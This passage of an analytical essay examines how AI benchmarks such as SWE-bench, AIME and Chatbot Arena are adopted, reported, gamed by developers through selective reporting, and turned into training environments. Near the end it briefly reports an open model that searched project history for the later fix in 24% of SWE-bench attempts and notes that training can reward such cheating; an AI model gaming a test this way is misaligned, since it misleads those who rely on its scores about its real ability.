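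Low scores left plenty of room for a newcomer to set a record, but Jimenez and colleagues worried that the full test would intimidate people, and they created Lite partly to encourage adoption. Entrants could also make progress without training a model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, so a small company or a few students could achieve a tenfold improvement if they could pay for access to GPT-4. This probably did a lot to fill the leaderboard, and it gave the large developers many outsiders working on how to use their models.

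Convenience seems to have mattered less to SWE-bench's success than the usual advice suggests. The test was hard to run, the same problem that Wei says limited BIG-Bench's uptake. In the Snorkel AI interview, Yang calls the original installation method a "nightmare for reproducibility" and takes the blame for rejecting Jimenez's suggestion to use Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The team released a Docker version in June 2024, according to the project's news page, three months after Devin had made the test famous. Cognition had adapted the scoring software itself. A company that badly wants a result will put up with some inconvenience, though the easier version probably helped later entrants.

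With only one success to study, nobody can say how much each factor contributed, but the order of events suggests that commercial timing, the factor a university group controls least, was decisive.

### Would maintainers merge the solutions?

Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that passing tests does not guarantee good code, because models often write solutions that are less thorough or readable than a human programmer's. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how much this matters. It asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches written by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of them had passed the automatic scorer while 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers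 whether a person or a model had written a patch.

Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers' scores for the models averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scorer's. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the automatic scorer.

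Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions, but in others the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Claude 4 Opus was accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than the Claude models'.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap. It leaves out the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on just 47 human solutions and gives the 68% a standard error of nearly 7 points. If the true figure were 55%, close to the bottom of the plausible range, the gap would shrink to about 18 points by a rough calculation, which is still large. METR also found that the maintainers' verdicts improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, but it considers this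 only weak evidence, partly because the difference mostly disappears when METR counts only the models that were the best at their release.

The reviews also differed from normal practice. The issues were old, the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, and they might have recognised some of the human solutions. METR used a single scaffold, and newer models may do better. Most importantly, the models got one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally receive comments and revise the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. But fixing them would not raise a model's SWE-bench score, because a clumsy patch that passes the tests earns the same point as one a maintainer would merge.

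## Which tests developers report and who wrote them

A single success like SWE-bench is weak evidence of how often developers report university tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) provides a broader count, which covers the 2025 model releases of 11 developers. Four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai), and the other seven are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The researchers chose them for their models' results on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and for their place in Stanford's AI Index.

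The researchers read the announcements of 139 releases and noted by hand every benchmark they named. Of these announcements, 27 named none. The other 112 named 231 different benchmarks, after the researchers merged different names for the same test. They left out system cards and research papers because they wanted to know how developers advertise their models to the public, so their data miss any test that a developer ran privately or reported only elsewhere.

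Some developers release far more models than others, so a simple count would favour whatever tests the busiest ones prefer. Baack and colleagues instead rank benchmarks by a popularity score:

P = √(D × R)

Each benchmark's score is √(D × R), where D is the number of developers that reported it and R is the number of releases in which they reported it. A test that one developer reports in 36 releases scores √(1 × 36) = 6, while a test that nine developers report in 16 releases scores √(9 × 16) = 12.

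### Few tests in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular test was AIME 2025, that year's edition of an American mathematics contest for school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most reported test appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

This makes models hard to compare. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time and the tenth test 6% of the time. The real overlap is probably higher because rivals watch each other, but two models will often have few scores in common.

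Many benchmarks were not mentioned by any developer. Of the 231 that were, only 85 were mentioned by more than one. This also matters to anyone who hopes to influence developers, because a test that only one company uses can redirect much less spending than one the whole industry uses.

A benchmark's authors don't control how developers present it, even when it is widely used. LiveCodeBench, a university test made from programming contest problems, was the third most popular benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, which is defensible for contest problems. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", which is harder to defend.

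### More authors from companies

Baack and colleagues also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked, using the affiliations in their papers. Overall, 43.9% of the authors were in industry and 39.0% at universities, and most of the rest were at non-profits. The balance tips further towards industry for benchmarks published in 2025, above all for those that Western developers used:

| Benchmarks used by | Industry, all years | Universities, all years | Industry, published 2025 | Universities, published 2025 |
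|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 39.0% | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 38.2% | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 42.8% | 46.2% | 45.4% |

The 64.5% is the share of new benchmarks' authors who worked in industry, not the share of benchmarks that companies wrote. If four university groups each publish a test with six authors and one company publishes a test with 44, industry supplies 65% of the authors but 20% of the tests. The 231 benchmarks have roughly 2,400 authors in total, or between ten and eleven each on average, but the number varies widely. SWE-bench had seven, while Humanity's Last Exam had 22 organisers and hundreds of question contributors. Counting or omitting those contributors could shift the percentages noticeably.

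Another weakness of the comparison between old and new benchmarks is that a company can report its own test on the day it publishes it, whereas Devin's SWE-bench score came five months after the benchmark was published. Tests from 2025 that developers reported that year would therefore come disproportionately from industry even if developers eventually reported university tests just as often. The data cover only one year of announcements, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot use them to study longer trends.

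Baack and colleagues also misdate SWE-bench Verified. They describe it as by far the most widely adopted benchmark of 2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2024. Their runner-up, Humanity's Last Exam, should be listed as the most widely adopted 2025 benchmark instead. The correction hardly affects the wider picture, since about 65 of the benchmarks date from 2025, but it makes the uptake of new tests look slower.

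A shift towards industry is still plausible because the gap among Western developers is so large. But these figures can't show how many of the tests developers rely on came from universities. Looking at each test individually is a better way to find out.

### Origins of the 15 most reported tests

The table lists the 15 benchmarks with the highest popularity scores in 2025. The last column gives each test's rank among closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Only 35 of the 139 releases were closed, but they included the main models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

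| Rank | Test | Who wrote it | Origin | Rank, closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Contest organisers | School mathematics contest | 3 |
| 2 | GPQA Diamond (science) | New York University | University | 1 |
| 3 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | Berkeley, MIT, Cornell | University | 14 |
| 4 | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | Waterloo, Toronto, Carnegie Mellon | University | 16 |
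| 5 | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Contest organisers | School mathematics contest | 5 |
| 6 | MMMU (questions with images) | Mainly Waterloo and Ohio State | University | 2 |
| 7 | SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Princeton, Chicago, OpenAI | Mixed | 4 |
| 8 | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | OpenAI | Company | 7 |
| 9 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Mixed | 6 |
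| 10 | MMLU (many subjects) | Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago, Illinois | University | 35 |
| 11 | MATH (mathematics) | Berkeley | University | 24 |
| 11 | MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | MMLU's authors, translated by OpenAI | Mixed | 8 |
| 13 | Aider Polyglot (coding) | Maker of Aider, an open-source coding tool | Independent | 8 |
| 13 | IFEval (following instructions) | Google, Yale | Mixed | 24 |
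| 15 | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | Harvard and MIT students | School mathematics contest | 18 |

Six of the 15 tests came from universities: GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, MMLU and MATH. Two more, SWE-bench Verified and MMMLU, are company revisions of university tests, so eight began at universities. Only SimpleQA came from a company alone. Companies therefore contributed much less to the most popular tests than the authorship percentages suggest.

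Some of the labels are a matter of judgement. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 authors, 17 of them at universities. The lead author was at IN.AI Research and four others were independent. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives no affiliation for one author. Two of GPQA's eight authors also had posts at AI companies. IFEval is closer to a company test than "mixed" implies, since *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists seven authors at Google and one at Yale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is mixed in another sense, because its organisers came from a non-profit and a company.

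University authors also used companies' models to build their tests. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo write six extra wrong options per question, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for supposedly wrong options that were actually right. Human experts reviewed the results. *LiveCodeBench* used GPT-4-Turbo to help generate tests for contest problems whose hidden tests were unavailable. This probably saved a lot of labour, and it helps explain how academics could build tests with hundreds or thousands of items.

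Some of the same researchers worked on several of the six university tests, so the tests' successes are not independent. Berkeley researchers worked on three of them and Waterloo researchers on two. Hendrycks led MMLU and MATH, and was a senior organiser of Humanity's Last Exam. Four of the Waterloo researchers who worked on MMMU also worked on MMLU-Pro. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. A group with a well-known test presumably finds it easier to get its next one noticed, so a test from an unknown group is probably less likely to be adopted than this table suggests.

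### What the mathematics contests add

Three of the 15 tests were not designed for AI. AIME and HMMT are competitions for talented school students, and AI developers adopted their questions. Harvard and MIT students run HMMT, but it is hardly an attempt by academics to influence AI companies.

AIME also has far fewer questions than benchmark authors are usually advised to include. Wei recommended at least 1,000, and a year's AIME has 30. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and at 90% it is still more than 5. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise from variation in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which 30 problems the organisers set.

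AIME offers new questions every year, numerical answers that a program can check, and a level of difficulty that people already understand. AI researchers also don't have to write the questions themselves. Developers evidently cared more about these qualities than about statistical precision.

In mathematics, contests and university tests overlap. For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from contests, including AIME. They added a standard format for final answers, so that a program would treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 5. They also set aside 7,500 problems with worked solutions for training. These additions made the contest problems easier to use as a benchmark, but by 2025 developers were willing to take problems directly from contests.

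### Closed models favour fewer university tests

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for 94 of the 139 releases, so the overall ranking partly reflects their developers' preferences. LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro are the top two tests among open-weight models but rank 14th and 16th among closed ones. MMLU ranks first among the ten fully open-source releases and 35th among closed models.

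Of the nine tests in the table that rank eighth or better among closed models, only GPQA Diamond and MMMU are wholly university work, and they rank first and second. This is good evidence both that frontier developers report university tests and that very few such tests rank that high.

The tests developers report also differ by region. MMMU ranks second among Western developers and 30th among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranks sixth in the West and first in China.

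Doubts about a test's accuracy don't seem to prevent its adoption. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the test's mentions came after this criticism. The test was only six months old and still spreading at the time, so the criticism may have slowed its adoption.

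### Developers' own tests

Developers wrote or co-wrote 36 of the 231 benchmarks and used them to evaluate their own models. OpenAI reported ten of its own. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) were published in 2025. By a rough calculation, developers wrote or co-wrote 29% of the 65 or so benchmarks from 2025 and about 10% of the older ones. The same caution applies to this comparison as to the authorship figures, because a developer can adopt its own test immediately.

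Tests that developers build themselves can be useful. A company may need to measure something that no outsider has tested, and SWE-bench Verified became a standard for OpenAI's rivals too. But the developer has an obvious conflict of interest, because it chooses the questions, the scoring rule and when to publish. These tests also take up space in announcements that might otherwise have gone to a university's test.

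A company can be involved in a test without being named on it. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. Both organisations kept this quiet until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and used its FrontierMath results as a selling point. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The secrecy deprived readers of information they needed to judge o3's score, though it doesn't prove the score was wrong. Sorting benchmarks into "independent" and "company" by author affiliation would have put FrontierMath in the wrong group.

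### How much difference selection can make

Developers choose which scores to publish, and this alone can make a model look better than an equally good rival, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good, but chance and small differences in training produce gaps between their scores on each of 20 tests. The gaps average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If one developer publishes only the results of the five tests most favourable to its own model, that model will appear to lead by about 2.4 points.

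The scores listed under one model's name may come from several models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. As Branford and Kraft point out, widespread misconduct is hard to prove, and one admission doesn't establish that other developers do the same.

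Selection also operates on whole subjects. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety problems, which developers usually leave to their system cards.

### Release reports in 2026

The tests in announcements have continued to change. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, set out to check important benchmarks for faulty items. To choose the benchmarks, they took the main results tables from the release reports of five models released in March and April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They merged variant names, kept the benchmarks that at least two of the reports cited, and dropped duplicates and tests outside the audit's scope.

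They reviewed some of the audit's findings by hand, drawing on 12 of these frontier benchmarks:

- for coding and computer use: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, Terminal-Bench 2 and OSWorld-Verified
- for other work with tools: Toolathlon, τ²-Bench, BrowseComp and Finance Agent
- for knowledge, reasoning and professional work: Humanity's Last Exam, IMO-AnswerBench, MMMU-Pro and GDPval.

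Of the 12, only SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam were also among the 15 most reported tests of 2025. This somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because the 12 are a sample and the audit also covered GPQA Diamond and AIME. The shift toward agent benchmarks is clearer, since they make up at least eight of the 12, whereas SWE-bench Verified was the only clear example in the 2025 table. Baack and colleagues had already found that mathematics and general knowledge tests lost ground to tests of planning and tool use during 2025.

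At least four of the 12 tests in the newer set still build on university work: the two versions of SWE-bench; MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU; and OSWorld-Verified, from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. OpenAI wrote GDPval and BrowseComp. Two reports out of five is a low bar for a consensus, and five releases are too few to show whether the university share is rising or falling. They do suggest that groups with one established test can keep appearing in the announcements by revising it.

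Most of the 168 benchmarks in the audit came from a different source, the papers accepted for the benchmark track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. That track alone therefore produced more new tests in a year than the roughly 65 from 2025 that the 11 developers together reported. Some of the conference's benchmarks may find users later, but researchers publish far more benchmarks than developers have room for in their announcements.

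### Why a missing score is hard to interpret

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with four leading ones in August 2026: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Agarwal and Jain found no published score for any of the four on MMLU or on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. Leading developers still used some university tests. GPT-5.6 scored 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6 on MMLU-Pro.

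Developers probably dropped MMLU and MATH-500 because the tests were saturated, but a missing score can have other explanations. Agarwal and Jain list four possibilities: the developer never ran the test, ran it without disclosing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it inapplicable to the model. They found no standard benchmark results for eight of the 12 AI model developers that the Indian government supports. Some of those developers' models may be weak and others untested or unreleased, but outsiders can't tell which from the public record.

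Counting the announcements that report a benchmark can therefore understate its influence. An engineering team might run its model on a university test every day for months and use the results to guide its work, then leave the score out of the announcement because a rival did better.

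## How a reported test becomes a training target

Benchmarks are most useful to developers before a model is finished, when scores can still change their decisions. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Nathan Lambert says that developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, training settings and the version they release. Lambert worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two models from the Allen Institute for AI. According to him, AI companies work to raise their scores on about 50 priority tests and report some of the public ones at the end. No company discloses which public tests it tuned its models on and which it saved for a final check.

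This agrees with Wei's description of team leaders who pick a test for their researchers to optimise. Both accounts support the premise that developers train towards tests, though neither shows how many of those tests come from universities. Lambert also thinks popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time, which supports the suspicion that training goals influence benchmarks too.

A higher score can come from real improvement, luck or memorisation, depending on what the developer did to get it.

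### Choosing between versions by score

In the mildest case, a developer trains several versions of a model, tests them all and keeps the one with the best score. That score will be somewhat too high, even though no test question enters the training data.

Scores vary by chance even when the model doesn't change. Lambert's team ran the same tests three times on 14 models and found a standard deviation of 1.48 percentage points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, its score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.3 points on GPQA and 0.3 points on MMLU.

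Usually the versions do differ in ability. If σ is the standard deviation due to chance and τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true abilities, the real share of the winner's lead is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If true ability and chance error each vary across versions with a standard deviation of 1.48 points, the best-scoring of ten versions will lead the average by about 3.2 points on GPQA, and half of that lead will reflect better ability. Choosing by score improves the model in this case, but by less than the score suggests. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that cheat at machine learning tasks, lists repeated scoring on the same held-out questions among the ways a test can leak into a model.

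Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) report in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team settled on their mixes of pretraining text after extensive trials on benchmarks. If, for example, adding textbooks raises a trial model's MMLU score, developers will give the full-sized model more textbooks, and it will probably learn more from them. A benchmark can influence training this way even if nobody at the company writes practice questions for it.

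### Practising the same kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test during training that doesn't involve training on the test items themselves. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instructions with example answers to their pretraining data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The researchers consider this practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but wanted to know how much it distorts comparisons between models.

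They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Because the newer models might simply have had more computation, the researchers fitted this equation:

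A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which is not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training, and some rose from chance-level scores to well above chance. Models built with more compute still scored higher afterwards, so the lead didn't shrink just because every model had reached the ceiling.

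Memorised answers probably don't explain the original lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, testers normally compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the full text of each answer. Newer models had no lead in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer models had probably just become better at lettered multiple-choice questions.

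For MMLU, this means much of the apparent progress was in a minor skill that has little to do with knowing law or medicine. The GSM8K result is less damning, because practicing mathematics problems is a normal way to get better at mathematics, and the newer models may well have been more useful for it. The experiment shows only that older models could catch up with the same practice. It covered downloadable models from before 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's frontier models is unknown. In 2026, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed the train-before-test method, which extends the same adjustment to model rankings in general.

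Some benchmarks include training data. Lambert describes the training portions of MATH and GSM8K as high-quality data that was crucial for a time, and thinks it is rational for a developer that doesn't track those tests to train on that data. The Berkeley group that set aside 7,500 MATH problems for training could therefore influence a company that didn't track its MATH score.

### Turning SWE-bench into training data

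A developer can use an agent benchmark's scoring software for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning environment supplies the task, tools and grader this requires, and a SWE-bench item run in a scaffold already has all three.

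A model learns nothing from a task at which it always fails or always succeeds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and suppliers of training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts. Very low scores at launch may attract attention to a benchmark, but tasks that hard can be nearly useless for training.

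SWE-bench's creators had released about 19,000 training examples, but without working installations of the software. Models could learn from them only by imitating the finished patches. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, filled this gap with a team from three universities and Apple. They built SWE-Gym as follows:

1. They ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on 358 other projects, which gave 64,689 candidate tasks.
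2. They chose 11 projects with many tasks and set up working installations, which took about 200 hours of human work.
3. They used SWE-bench's validation script to check that each human solution made more tests pass, and kept 2,438 tasks.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was trained to imitate 491 of their successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. It also got stuck repeating the same action less often, which had happened on 29.4% of the Verified items before training. Getting stuck less often should also help with software tasks very different from those in SWE-bench.

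*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reversed the procedure to avoid most of the installation work. The team installed one version of each project, used a language model or a simple script to insert bugs, and kept each bug that made at least one test fail. A language model also wrote a description of each problem. This yielded about 50,000 tasks for $1,360 and some 20 hours of one researcher's time. After training on 5,016 successful attempts by stronger models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.2% on Verified, 33.4 points higher than before training.

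| Training set | Published | Tasks | Projects | Trained model's score on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | December 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | April 2025 | 4,578 | 10 | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith | April 2025 | 50,137 | 128 | 40.2% |
| SWE-Universe | February 2026 | 807,693 | over 52,000 | 75.3% |

The models and training methods behind the scores in the table differ, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the training sets. But the sets have clearly grown, and the largest has about 330 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym had 14 months earlier. Other sets fall between these two in size. *SWE-Dev* (2025) followed SWE-bench's collection method with minor changes and produced 38,000 training tasks from 4,413 projects. SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 programming languages, according to the survey of earlier work in *SWE-MILE* (2026).

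*SWE-Universe* (2026) is the most important of these for judging influence, because Alibaba used the method on its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The model's 75.3% score also reflects the rest of its training, so it doesn't measure how much the new tasks added. But the paper is good public evidence that a large developer trained its leading model on the kind of task that SWE-bench introduced. One of SWE-smith's authors also worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, which gave the idea a direct route into the company.

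More training tasks do not always help. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that, under the same training procedure, SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym, although it is about 20 times as large. The researchers attribute this to SWE-Gym's real bug reports. Training on their own collection of real tasks raised a Qwen model's score on Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. Yang and colleagues had found a smaller difference between real and artificial bugs. A model trained on reversed human repairs scored 9.2%, while training on two kinds of artificial bugs gave 8.8% and 8.6%, well within the margin of error.

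It is harder to tell how much of these gains reflects real ability. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and *R2E-Gym* (2025) all excluded the 12 projects in SWE-bench from their training data, so their models must have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar code. But much of the improvement in these university experiments came from copying a stronger model, the same shortcut that Goel found in PostTrainBench.

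A developer could also train its model on the tested projects. Yang and colleagues further trained their model on 700 examples from SymPy, a mathematics program that is one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. Its score on 22 SymPy items rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, while its general performance fell slightly. With only 22 items, the gain could be partly luck. Still, Django alone supplies 37% of the original SWE-bench, so a company that trained heavily on Django could raise its model's score without making the model much better at programming in general. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that developers choose training examples so similar to SWE-bench's that the effect resembles memorisation.

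Training can also reinforce cheating. Lambert mentions an open model that, in 24% of its SWE-bench attempts, searched the project's history for the fix that was later made. If a training environment leaves that history in place, the grader will reward the model for finding the solution instead of writing one. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality in an environment.

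### What developers buy

Developers now pay outside companies for large numbers of these tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. One standard product is the kind of task used in SWE-bench Verified, which requires repairing a program until its tests pass. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

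These prices are far higher than the cost of SWE-smith's tasks, which is less than three cents each, not counting labour. But a developer may spend more on computation for a task than on the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computation per task from Mechanize, a company in this business. If a cheap task had a faulty grader, the developer would waste that money.

The size of the total market is uncertain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks, but it would still be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research computing in 2026. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*,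 citing a Forbes estimate from November 2026, puts the six largest Chinese developers' spending with US data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year. That total includes some training environments, but nobody has given a separate figure for them.

Some suppliers build the test and the training material together. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that tests models on financial work and sells environments aimed at their weaknesses. In August 2026 it released a benchmark of 88 tasks based on company acquisitions, on which the best of seven frontier models averaged 51%. Its chief executive says four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. Bespoke Labs also makes environments for both training and testing, and it raised $40 million from investors including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina,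 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

A benchmark from such a company is partly an advertisement for its environments. University groups seldom have anything to sell, so a developer that wants to score higher on their tests has to make the practice tasks itself or buy them elsewhere. That gives academics less control over how developers respond. It also means a few researchers can prompt work that others pay for, although developers might have bought much of it anyway. Academics do have relevant skills. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people at writing training tasks are probably those who create benchmarks that others use.

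SWE-bench may be losing influence in this market. One supplier said coding environments were moving from simple tests of a code fix towards a programmer's whole working setup, including a code editor and a system for tracking jobs. Demand is also growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at Berkeley in 2023, has no fixed set of questions. Visitors type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, wrote that its scores had begun to affect billions of dollars of investment.

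The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points to just under 52%.

Developers could test unreleased versions of their models on the site under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests and tracked these private tests from January to March 2025. They counted 10 versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private tests from academic laboratories.

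Publishing the best of many results exaggerates a model's score, for the same reason that choosing the best of ten versions on GPQA does. Singh and colleagues simulated the size of this effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. More versions cannot produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so neither figure is reliable.

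They also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly larger than chance would normally produce.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives an initial gain of similar size. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would lead the average by about 14 points before any new votes came in.

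But this covers only the part of the gain that comes from luck. When versions really differ, a developer can pick the one whose answers voters like best, and new votes will confirm its lead. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable if visitors' votes are a good guide to quality, but if visitors favor charm or length, the company will choose a more charming or long-winded model that is no better at anything else.

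Private tests also give developers training data, because a company that runs its own model on the site sees every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They trained models with different amounts of this data and tested them on ArenaHard, whose prompts resemble the site's. Raising the data's share of the training examples from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data helped little on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that training on a leaderboard's prompts mainly improves performance on similar prompts.

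Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. It also promised changes after the criticism. For example, if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will label the released model's score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

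The accusations against Llama 4 vary in strength. The 27 private versions are well documented, but LMArena's rules allowed them. LeCun, a former senior insider, said the team used different models for different benchmarks, but he gave few details. Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard may differ from the one the public can use, and refer to press coverage of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the released models. The most serious claim is that Meta trained Llama 4 on reworded test questions. Nobody has proved this, and Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) mention it only as an allegation in *Benchmarking is Broken*.

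### Training on the test items

Training on the test items is the most direct way to raise the score and improves ability the least. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to 40% of the items on a test of those problems. It will score 70% on the test, from the memorised 40% plus half of the remaining 60%, but still 50% on new problems.

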